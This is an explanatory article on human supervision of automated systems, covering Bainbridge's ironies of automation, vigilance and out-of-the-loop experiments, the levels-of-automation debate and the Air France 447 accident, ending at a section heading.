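# Human supervision of autonomous systems: watching versus taking part, and the limits of human takeover as a failsafe

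## What a person who supervises automation is asked to do

In human supervision of an autonomous system, a machine carries out a task while a person watches, ready to step in. The supervisor remains responsible for the outcome without doing the task moment by moment. Airlines, power companies, carmakers, hospitals and software firms all use this arrangement, and many of them count it as a safety feature because someone is there if the machine goes wrong. When the person resumes control, it is called a takeover, whether or not the machine has signalled for one.

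On a motorway, adaptive cruise control can keep a car's distance from the car ahead while a second system keeps it in its lane, so the driver has nothing to do for long stretches. The Queensland Government, in *Journey to driverless cars*, tells drivers using such systems that they are still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and that they must supervise constantly. If the lane markings disappear at roadworks and the car begins to drift towards a barrier, the driver has to notice the drift, understand that the system has lost the lane and will not correct itself, choose between steering and braking, and act before the car reaches the barrier. The driver has only a few seconds for all four steps. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* estimates that an automated drive can go from safe to fatal in a handful or two of seconds, while a supervisor whose mind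 has wandered can easily need tens of seconds to understand the road situation again.

That grasp is called situation awareness, and it consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* applies the idea to analysts who guard computer networks, whose understanding of an attack is limited by how well they attend to a tedious stream of mostly false alerts. Drivers build up situation awareness in the course of steering, but someone who has only been watching may lack it at the moment of takeover. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for cases where people who have been watching automation are worse at detecting its failures, and then at controlling the system by hand, than people who have been doing the task.

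The motorway driver is using Level 2 automation, as defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver must watch it constantly. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a freeway, and the driver need not watch the road but must respond to a request to take over. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator, describes Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". At this level the system needs no driver within set limits, such as a mapped city centre.

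Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the vehicle can always reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state such as standing on the hard shoulder with hazard lights on. A Level 4 vehicle can do so whenever it cannot continue. A Level 3 vehicle may manage it where the shoulder is clear, but the standard does not guarantee it everywhere, so the driver remains part of the safety design. Newer rules narrow this difference. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires a vehicle that relies on a human fallback to stop safely by itself if that person fails to respond, according to a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*.

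### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what is wrong with the supervisor's job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She started from a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the conditions a person needs to do either of these added duties.

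Manual control skills fade without use, especially the feel for how hard and when to act. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and sets the output swinging around the target. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore perform like a novice when taking over. Takeovers also tend to come when something has already broken, which demands more skill than normal running does. The out-of-practice expert cannot easily tell whether an odd response from the plant is a symptom of the fault or the result of a misjudged correction.

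Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people use it less often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching alone does not replace this experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Even an operator whose skill and knowledge are intact needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge described this picture as the results of predictions and decisions the operator has already made about what the process will do next and what to do about it, rather than a set of raw readings. It takes time to build. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act at once doesn't have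 that time and has to decide on minimal information.

Bainbridge argued that operators cannot be relied on simply to watch an automated plant and call someone more skilled when needed. She cited wartime research on attention, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. The plant therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

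Bainbridge's other answer, that the supervisor's task is impossible, is about competence rather than attention. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, then no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and must do so with the same human judgement that the company had found inadequate.

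Bainbridge's paper is an argument with brief references to other people's studies, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The contrast between experts' smooth control and novices' oscillation is evidence that skill matters, but it does not measure how the same experts change after years of monitoring. The checking problem is also less serious when an outcome is easier to judge than the decision behind it. A driver who knows nothing about how the car reaches its decisions can still see that it is heading for a barrier. Supervisors have much less to go on when bad outcomes show up late, as with a drug dose or a long piece of code. Researchers and accident investigators have nonetheless kept returning to her work. Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US transport safety board, reused the title *Ironies of Automation* for a tribute in which he found some 1,800 scholarly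 works citing the original and judged its problems still unresolved.

### How well people watch

The half-hour figure goes back to Norman Mackworth, who in 1943 set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). His clock test reproduced only the most monotonous part of the job. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one equal step every second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one per 100 ticks, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, or about one per 150. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between.

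Detection by Mackworth's watchers dropped steeply in the first half-hour and did not recover over the rest of a two-hour watch. This decline over time in how well people detect rare signals is called the vigilance decrement. The early drop was about 10 to 15 percent, so the watchers got worse at the job but could still do it, and Bainbridge's word "impossible" is strong for what Mackworth measured. Even a modest rise in misses can still be too much where a single miss kills someone. Mackworth's clock results also don't translate directly to a car or a control room. People may find it easier to watch a real scene because it is richer than a blank dial. But real failures are far rarer than one every two minutes, which probably doesn't help people detect them.

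A half-hour break fully restored performance. In another version of the experiment, participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the only call came, an hour in. Telling people that an aircraft had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude in *The vigilance decrement* that rest, a salient interruption or feedback on performance can reduce the decrement, but urging people to be attentive cannot. The telephone message was itself an appeal to try harder, so that result doesn't fully separate the effect of the interruption from that of the appeal. But the danger-zone result suggests that the interruption helped more. If so, an instruction to "constantly supervise" is among the weaker remedies.

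Psychologists still disagree about what it is that declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick signals out of noise, separates two possibilities. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, written d′ and calculated as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The other is the criterion, meaning how much evidence a person wants before reporting a signal. Imagine a watcher who starts by catching 80 percent of signals and raising a false alarm on 5 percent of non-signals, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Later the catches fall to 65 percent. If false alarms have fallen to 2 percent as well, d′ is still about 2.4: the watcher sees nearly as well as before but has become reluctant to report. If false alarms have stayed at 5 percent, d′ is down to 2.0 and the watcher really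 is telling signals apart less well.

Two teams published opposite answers in 1963, and Klein and Feltmate show that the dispute remains unresolved. Many experiments produce so few false alarms that the calculation is unreliable, and a person who looks away or daydreams for a few minutes reports nothing during that time, which can look like a mixture of the two. The difference matters outside the laboratory because a supervisor who sees the fault but hesitates needs an easy way to intervene without being blamed, whereas one who has stopped looking needs a break or something to do.

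The vigilance decrement sets in within a single sitting, while automation complacency develops over a longer period. A complacent supervisor checks an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, usually after a run of good performance. Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring effectively when the equipment has worked acceptably for a long time. It is hard to establish whether a particular supervisor is complacent, because that requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. If a system fails once a year, a person who glances at it every few minutes may be behaving sensibly, and will very likely be looking elsewhere when it fails.

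### Approving, watching and being called

Phrases like "human oversight" cover jobs that put quite different demands on people. In one arrangement the machine waits before each action until a person approves it, as some coding tools do before they run a command. Slow reactions then cost time and not safety. What suffers is the check itself. The approver has to judge, over and over, decisions of the kind Bainbridge thought people could not judge, and may slide into approval fatigue, granting requests without reading them. (Clinicians develop a similar condition, alert fatigue, after too many false or unimportant warnings.)

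When a supervisor watches and can stop the machine, the machine goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. If the person has nothing to do until something goes wrong, this is passive monitoring, and the vigilance decrement and complacency apply in full. Level 2 driving can easily become passive monitoring. Some systems are designed to prevent this through active engagement, in which the person keeps doing a regular part of the task, such as steering, while automation does the rest.

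Some supervisors only have to respond when called. SAE International calls this receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can notice a ringing telephone or fire alarm without having been monitoring it. A Level 3 driver only has to be receptive. So does a remote assistance worker, who sends advice or information to a driverless vehicle that has met something it cannot handle, but does not drive it. Nobody has to stare at a quiet display, so the half-hour limit no longer matters much. But the system must detect its own difficulty and call for help, and the person then has to respond without having followed the situation. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request, whereas the process-plant operators Bainbridge described gave themselves at least a quarter of an hour. A road is easier to understand than a process plant, though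 how much easier has to be determined by experiment.

### The objection that people are also what rescues systems

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to the view that people are the weak part of a system. They argue that human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines, has always compared the two by standards that suit machines. It has therefore treated variation in human performance as a defect to remove by training, procedures, design or automation. But designers never foresee all the conditions their systems will meet, so work as they imagine it differs from work as people do it. People adapt to fill the gap, and most systems would stop functioning without this variability.

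One example comes from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of a new system for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. As delivered, the system did not let the anaesthetic team follow rapid changes in blood pressure. So before each procedure, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors and rearranged the windows until the display was usable. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time.

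The objection is a strong one against research based mostly on accidents. Shifts on which an operator quietly fixed a problem are rarely reported, so the record probably makes people look worse than they are. The objection is weaker than it may seem as a reply to Bainbridge, and Hollnagel and Dekker do not really offer it as one. They borrow her definition of an irony and start from her point that a more advanced system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. The hospital staff in their example were working directly with the equipment, knew it well and adapted before the procedure began. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. Hollnagel and Dekker give examples but no counts, so it remains unclear how often someone who has only been watching manages a rescue in the time available.

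### Four questions to put to each case

The time budget for a takeover is the interval between the request to take over and the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. Takeover time runs from the request or hazard to the person's first control action. It is shorter than the time needed to regain good control, so a driver can grab the wheel within the budget and still crash. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable if a process can stay safe without intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, responses practiced on a realistic simulator may gain time. Failures that run their course within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

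Much then depends on whether the machine can stop safely by itself. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge saw no reason to involve a person in it. A car can often reach a minimal risk condition by stopping at the roadside. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so a person or a system has to keep flying it.

Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. Operators of a more reliable system face fewer failures but are less prepared for each one. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

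A supervisor also needs an accurate mental model, which is a working idea of how the system behaves and what it can and cannot handle. A driver who wrongly believes that the car will brake for a stationary lorry can be alert and looking straight at the lorry, and still act too late. Automation can contribute to the error. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault also hides it, because the readings stay steady until the trend is beyond control. A supervisor can also mistake an unfamiliar but safe manoeuvre for a failure and interrupt it halfway.

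## Experiments comparing people who control a system with people who only watch it

By the time Bainbridge wrote, a few researchers had tested part of the argument directly. They had people either control a system or watch it, changed something in the system, and timed how long people took to notice. Their first results conflicted. In a 1969 experiment by Young, watchers took two to five times as long as active controllers to detect a sudden change in how the system responded. Ephrath reported the reverse in 1975, using simulated landings. People missed fewer failures, and found them sooner, when an autopilot was handling the part of the flight that failed. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) tried to determine which result was typical and why the other differed.

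### Steering a cursor and watching one

Wickens and Kessel tested five male students taking basic flight training at the University of Illinois. A target moved along a partly predictable path on a small screen, and the task was to keep a cursor on it while a random disturbance pushed the cursor around. Each student steered the cursor with a hand stick in one condition and watched a simulated autopilot steer it in the other. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot's time delay for each student until it tracked about as well as that student did, so that neither condition had the advantage of more accurate tracking.

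The fault was a change in how the cursor answered the stick. In the notation of control engineering, the cursor's response on each axis was

Y = (1 − a)/s + a/s²,

where the first term makes the stick set the cursor's speed and the second makes it set the cursor's acceleration. Normally a was 0.3, so speed dominated, and centring the stick more or less stopped the cursor. When the fault came, a jumped to 0.9. The cursor now tended to keep sliding after the student centred the stick, and stopping it took a push the other way. A trial lasted 150 seconds and contained four or six of these jumps at unpredictable moments. The student pulled a trigger on noticing one, and a response within six seconds counted as a hit.

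All five students were faster when they were steering. Wickens and Kessel described steering as considerably faster and only slightly less accurate, measuring accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. But on average the students missed more faults when steering. With no second task to do, they detected an average of 48 percent of faults when steering and 69 percent when watching. False alarms were about equally common, at 12 and 14 percent of the six-second intervals in which nothing had changed. Three of the five students account for most of the difference in accuracy.

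The likely reason is that a person who is steering adapts. As the student's hand adjusted to the sluggish cursor, the cursor moved back towards the target, leaving less visible evidence of a fault. Bainbridge made the same point about automatic controllers. Unlike a watcher, a steering student who missed the change may already have been coping with it.

### Feedback through the hands, or a better model of the system

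Wickens and Kessel had listed reasons to expect either result. A person who is steering can feel a fault as well as see it, because adapting to the fault changes how the hand has to move. That person also predicts the effect of each movement and then sees whether the prediction was right, which should produce a more exact mental model. A watcher cannot easily tell whether the autopilot or the disturbance caused a sudden cursor movement. However, steering takes effort away from looking for faults, and it hides evidence of them in the way just described.

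Wickens and Kessel found evidence that students who were steering detected faults partly by feel. Stick movements became faster after a fault and before the student reported it, and students who moved the stick faster in that interval tended to report sooner, though the correlation was modest. The timing of the detections was stronger evidence. Among students who were steering, the running total of detections climbed steeply for a little over a second after the fault and then much more slowly, suggesting a strong, brief signal followed by a weaker one. The curve for watching had no such bend. Wickens and Kessel took the early signal to be the feel of the hand adapting, and the later one to be the error remaining on the screen.

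This also explains Ephrath's result. Ephrath's failures were gradual sideways drifts of the aircraft, which a pilot can correct without handling the controls any differently, so the pilots would have felt little difference through their hands. Ephrath attributed much of the difference to workload. Wickens and Kessel tested this by giving the students a second tracking task for the other hand. The second task made detection worse by about the same amount in both conditions, and making it harder had little further effect on detection, even though it made the steering worse. Workload alone therefore doesn't explain why the two earlier experiments disagreed.

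They gave less weight to the better mental model because the same five students did both jobs, so whatever the students learned about the system by steering was available to them when they watched. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, removed that overlap by using separate groups. Eighteen male students, six to a group, worked for six consecutive days. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, a second group watched and then steered, and a third watched throughout.

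With separate groups, students who steered were both faster and more accurate than those who watched. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, their advantage was about five times as large as in the first study. Watchers did about as well as before, so the increase came entirely from better performance by those who steered. On the last three days, students who had first steered were reliably better at watching than students who were watching for the first time, while students who had already watched for three days were not reliably better than the first-time watchers. Students who switched from watching to steering had a small initial advantage from their earlier practice, but it was gone by their second day of testing.

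Feedback through the hands cannot explain the benefit to watchers who used to steer, because they were no longer moving the cursor when the benefit appeared. They must have carried over something they had learned. Comparison with the group that only watched rules out the possibility that more days in the laboratory help anyone. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, reported the one-way transfer as a main finding. It supports Bainbridge's worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, although a study of six students per group over a few days is weak evidence for a claim about careers.

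Inattention explains very little of these results. The trials lasted two and a half minutes, so the vigilance decrement had hardly any time to set in. Faults came roughly every half-minute, and the students had been told to look for them. These experiments therefore isolate a disadvantage of watching that remains even when the watcher is trying hard.

These experiments also involve a task in which the operator can feel the machine's behaviour through the controls. Without that physical feedback, people who take part can lose their advantage in detecting faults. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987), in *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection*, gave nine people a decision task on a microcomputer in which identical errors appeared whether the person or the computer was making the decisions. People told errors from non-errors better when the computer made the decisions. When they worked by hand,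 they reported a higher workload and were more reluctant to call something an error. Perhaps people are slower to suspect a decision they believe to be their own.

### When the automated task is a decision

Most supervisors today watch a machine that makes decisions rather than one that steers. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this kind of automation in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make decisions, and varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed, people had to decide for themselves.

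People who had been working with automation decided more slowly after the failure, and their slowness was associated with low situation awareness. Those who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris considered three explanations for the loss: people had become inattentive or complacent, they had lost feedback that manual work provides, or they had moved from active to passive processing, receiving the machine's conclusions without working through the problem. They judged the third the most likely. The experiment did not manipulate awareness separately, so it cannot show how far poor awareness caused the slow decisions, although later accounts have sometimes been less cautious.

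In the 1990s American aviation authorities were planning for Free Flight, under which pilots would choose and change their routes more freely and might eventually take over keeping aircraft apart. Air traffic controllers would then watch the traffic and step in only when something went wrong. Several groups of researchers tested working controllers in simulations to see what they would lose by watching traffic instead of controlling it.

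Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, trained controllers from different American centres on an invented sector, so that none of them already knew it. Each controller worked four half-hour scenarios, two in active control and two only monitoring, with moderate or heavy traffic. The researchers measured situation awareness by asking questions about the traffic and timing the answers. During active control, heavier traffic made no difference to the answers. During monitoring, answers were slower, and much slower when traffic was heavy. Controllers also repositioned more aircraft labels correctly from memory after active control than after monitoring.

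The same controllers said afterwards that their awareness had been just as good when they were monitoring. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on supervisors to notice and report that they have lost track. It is also a reason to distrust studies that rely on people's ratings of their own awareness.

Willems and Truitt also tracked the controllers' eyes. The controllers looked at things as often and for as long when monitoring as when actively controlling traffic, but in a different order. When monitoring, they understood less of the traffic despite watching it about as much, which is hard to explain by inattention and fits the account that Endsley and Kiris preferred. However, half an hour may be too short for attention to wander.

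Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) measured how early controllers spot two aircraft on course to pass too close. The figures here come from *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a set of reading notes on the experiment. Fourteen certified controllers (18 by another count) worked with about 11 aircraft in the moderate scenarios and 17 in the heavy ones. In active control, they detected potential conflicts and resolved them by issuing instructions to the aircraft. When monitoring, they only clicked a button to report a conflict. Both conditions used the same traffic, with the map rotated and the call signs changed so that controllers wouldn't recognise it.

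Active controllers flagged a conflict 251 seconds ahead on average, and monitors 197 seconds ahead. Monitors were no later than active controllers in moderate traffic but nearly two minutes later in heavy traffic. Together with Willems and Truitt's result, this suggests that a controller who only watches copes well enough until traffic is heavy, which is also when an emergency leaves the least room.

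But the controllers did not catch significantly more conflicts when they took part than when they only monitored. They missed about 65 percent of conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 percent in moderate traffic. Active control did give them more time to deal with the conflicts they noticed. Workload did not differ between the two jobs, whereas Willems and Truitt's controllers found monitoring easier. Metzger and Parasuraman's participants were new to traffic without fixed routes, and practice might narrow the gap between controlling and monitoring.

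Memory for one's own decisions probably explains part of the difference. A controller who has just told a pilot to climb has a reason to remember the altitude, while a monitor has only seen a number change. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers recalled altitudes better after active control (17 percent versus 6 percent), but the difference was only marginally significant, and their recall of where the aircraft were on the map did not differ. Willems and Truitt did find a difference in recall of aircraft positions. None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of memory from the broader difference between planning a solution and only looking for a problem.

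Attention seems to matter more once people have an aid to rely on. Metzger (2001), in *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management*, ran three simulations in which professional controllers had an automated aid for detecting conflicts. The aid improved their performance and lowered their workload while it was reliable. When it became unreliable, they performed better without it, which Metzger explained using records of where they had been looking. So inattention explains little of the laboratory difference between steering and watching, but it may well matter in real supervision, where the machine has been right for months.

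### What eighteen experiments have in common

These studies compare controlling a system with only watching it, but designers usually choose among many arrangements in between. Researchers therefore began to rank systems by how much the automation does. One widely used scheme divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

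Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness declined and people performed worse after the automation failed. These losses became marked when automation went from helping a person analyse the situation to selecting the action. A system that highlights two converging aircraft crosses this boundary if it also recommends which of them should turn.

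In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets in a simulated weapon-release task, and the pilot either kept the final decision to fire or handed that over as well. Pilots who kept the decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. Keeping one meaningful decision was an effective way to stay actively engaged, even though the computer did most of the work leading up to it. The kind of work a person keeps may also matter more than how much of the time they spend doing it. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, reports an experiment with thirty people that compared five levels of automation, from batch processing to full automation, and different shares of the time spent under automation. The level made more difference to performance and situation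 awareness than the share of time, which mainly affected how heavy the work felt.

The way Onnasch and colleagues combined their experiments limits what the result can tell a designer. They did not average the sizes of the effects. For each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked the outcomes by whether the differences were statistically significant, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau. With the usual correction for ties in the outcome,

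τ = (C − D) / √(N(N − T)),

where N is the number of pairs of systems, C the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D those they put in opposite order and T the pairs with tied outcomes. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, the least automated gives the best result and the other two tie. Then N is 3, D is 2, T is 1, and τ is −2/√6, or −0.82. A value of −1 or +1 says that the outcomes line up perfectly with the degree of automation. It says nothing about whether the difference was a tenth of a second or a crash, and a small experiment can easily score 0 because it failed to reach significance.

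### Do the results hold for professionals?

Kaber, who had helped to develop the idea of levels of automation, criticised the evidence behind it but still recommended keeping it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent years studying nuclear operators in realistic simulators, replied that he should have gone further. Their main complaint, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included participants other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise.

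Jamieson and Skraaning selected those four experiments and added one of their own. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) had military personnel plan routes for drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) gave active-duty personnel a futuristic scenario. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), tested experienced controllers with a conflict-detection aid, and Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots in a full simulator. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators used four levels of automated procedures in a full-scope simulator, a replica of the control room connected to a working model of the plant. The correlations between each outcome and the degree of automation are below. A dash means that Jamieson and Skraaning list no value for that outcome.

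| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | −0.816 | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 1 | – | – |
| Jamieson and Skraaning | 0 | – | 1 |

These experiments did not show the pattern that Onnasch and colleagues found. More automation helped routine performance in one experiment, hurt it in another and made no difference in three. The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved as the automation did more, and the effect was large. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they object to applying it to control rooms and cockpits. They point out that the meta-analysis contains no warning against doing so.

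Performance after the automation fails matters most for human takeover, but only one of the five experiments in the table has a value for it, and that experiment is not the nuclear study. The nuclear study therefore counts against two parts of the claimed pattern, the routine benefit and the loss of awareness, but doesn't show what happens when licensed operators have to carry on without automation they were used to. The single zero is also hard to reconcile with Metzger's dissertation, where professional controllers did worse with an unreliable aid than with none, though a zero on this scale can hide a real loss in one kind of event.

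Jamieson and Skraaning cite a Federal Aviation Administration working group that looked at airlines whose policies set fixed levels of automation. Several airlines dropped the levels after using them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer on and off separately, in combinations that don't fit a single scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker introduced two of the best-known lists of levels and asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody did.

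By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber admitted that individual experiments have produced conflicting results. He wanted researchers to describe the levels of automation in finer detail and test them under more realistic conditions, and he thought designers should keep using the current version until a better one is available. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that more detail is unlikely to rescue a framework that has produced imprecise predictions for decades. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model, arguing that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley defended levels of automation in a 2018 article, listed by her company, SA Technologies, as *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*.

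Part of the dispute is about whether a single scale of automation can predict how people will perform, and on that point Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger case. The nuclear experiment automated procedures, which may have left the crew more time to follow the plant. An aid that takes over the search for conflicts removes the activity that keeps a controller informed. Both count as more automation, but there is no obvious reason they should affect awareness in the same way. The evidence on cars is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find partial automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others find the same workload as in manual driving.

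The narrower claim, that people who only watch lose something, survives the criticism better. The air traffic controllers were professionals, yet they still understood the traffic less well, or spotted conflicts later, when they had no part in directing it. They were less expert than usual because the airspace was unfamiliar, but a supervisor facing a rare failure is in unfamiliar territory too. Task complexity cannot be the whole explanation either, since the disadvantage of monitoring appeared, or grew, for these controllers when traffic became heavier.

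How researchers measured awareness may matter as much as whom they tested. Willems and Truitt got one answer from timed questions and another from the controllers' own opinions. A correlation of 0 or 1 for "situation awareness" can rest on either kind of measure, and neither shows directly whether the person could have taken over. An experiment is still needed that has licensed operators work for a long time with automation that performs well, makes it fail without warning, and compares their recovery with that of crews who had kept making some of the decisions. Designers are also trying divisions of labour that don't depend on a scale. De Rooij's *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025) examines dividing the flights themselves between a controller and the automation.

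## Pilots as the fallback: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline accidents come closer than any laboratory study to that missing experiment, although they have no comparison group. The pilots are licensed professionals, the automation has nearly always worked, and when it fails they have to keep flying. In 2009 an Air France crew stalled an otherwise sound aircraft after losing their airspeed readings for about a minute. In 2018 and 2019 flight software brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Its designers had counted on pilots to override it if it went wrong.

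### From the loss of airspeed to impact

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet through a band of tropical storms. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders. It says the captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and the other was 37 and had 6,547. The younger man had been uneasy about turbulence and wanted to climb.

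By 2:10:05 ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

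The pilot flying took over almost at once, saying "I have the controls". He then moved the stick from side to side, nearly from stop to stop, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and began reading out failure messages in no clear order. His colleague also noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

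The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection it sounded again for 54 seconds, with a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall". The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The original fault ended about fifteen seconds into this warning, when all the airspeed displays were correct again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

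The other copilot announced "controls to the left" and took over, but the pilot flying took control back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything, but they could not explain what had happened. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its engines working. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon.

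Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning or the buffeting that came with it. Both copilots had noticed that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which stabilises the aircraft using nose angle and thrust instead of speed. The pilot flying never said what path he was trying to follow. The other copilot could not easily see his colleague's stick movements, and it was night, in cloud, so he had to work out his colleague's intentions from the instruments while also trying to diagnose the failure.

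### Why the stall warning stopped during the stall

The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough air flowing past them to give a valid reading. Airbus therefore had the computers reject the sensors' readings when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, mainly to prevent false alarms. The stall warning could not sound without a valid reading.

Air France 447 fell at an angle of attack of around 40 degrees, and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots although the aircraft was still in flight. The stall warning stopped just as the captain came back. About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. To anyone judging by the sound, lowering the nose seemed to cause the stall and raising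 it seemed to end it.

From then until impact, every valid angle-of-attack reading was at least 35 degrees, so the aircraft was stalled whether or not the warning was sounding. The crew had no angle-of-attack display to show them this. The BEA thought that the intermittent warning had made the captain's diagnosis considerably harder, but that it was doubtless already too late to recover. The reversed signal also cannot explain why the copilots did nothing effective during the 54 seconds when the warning sounded correctly and continuously.

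The BEA offered several possible reasons for this. Another alarm, warning that the aircraft had left its assigned altitude, had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, had disappeared and come back in a mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. A failure message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and the pilot flying later said "I have the impression we have speed". Pilots had been taught that buffeting could mean either flying too fast or stalling, although on the A330 only an approaching stall produces it. The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft was still in normal law and could not stall.

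The recorder data don't show which of these mattered most, but this crew was not alone in disbelieving a stall warning. The BEA studied earlier flights that lost airspeed readings in cruise and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it surprising and irrelevant.

### The response that the safety model required

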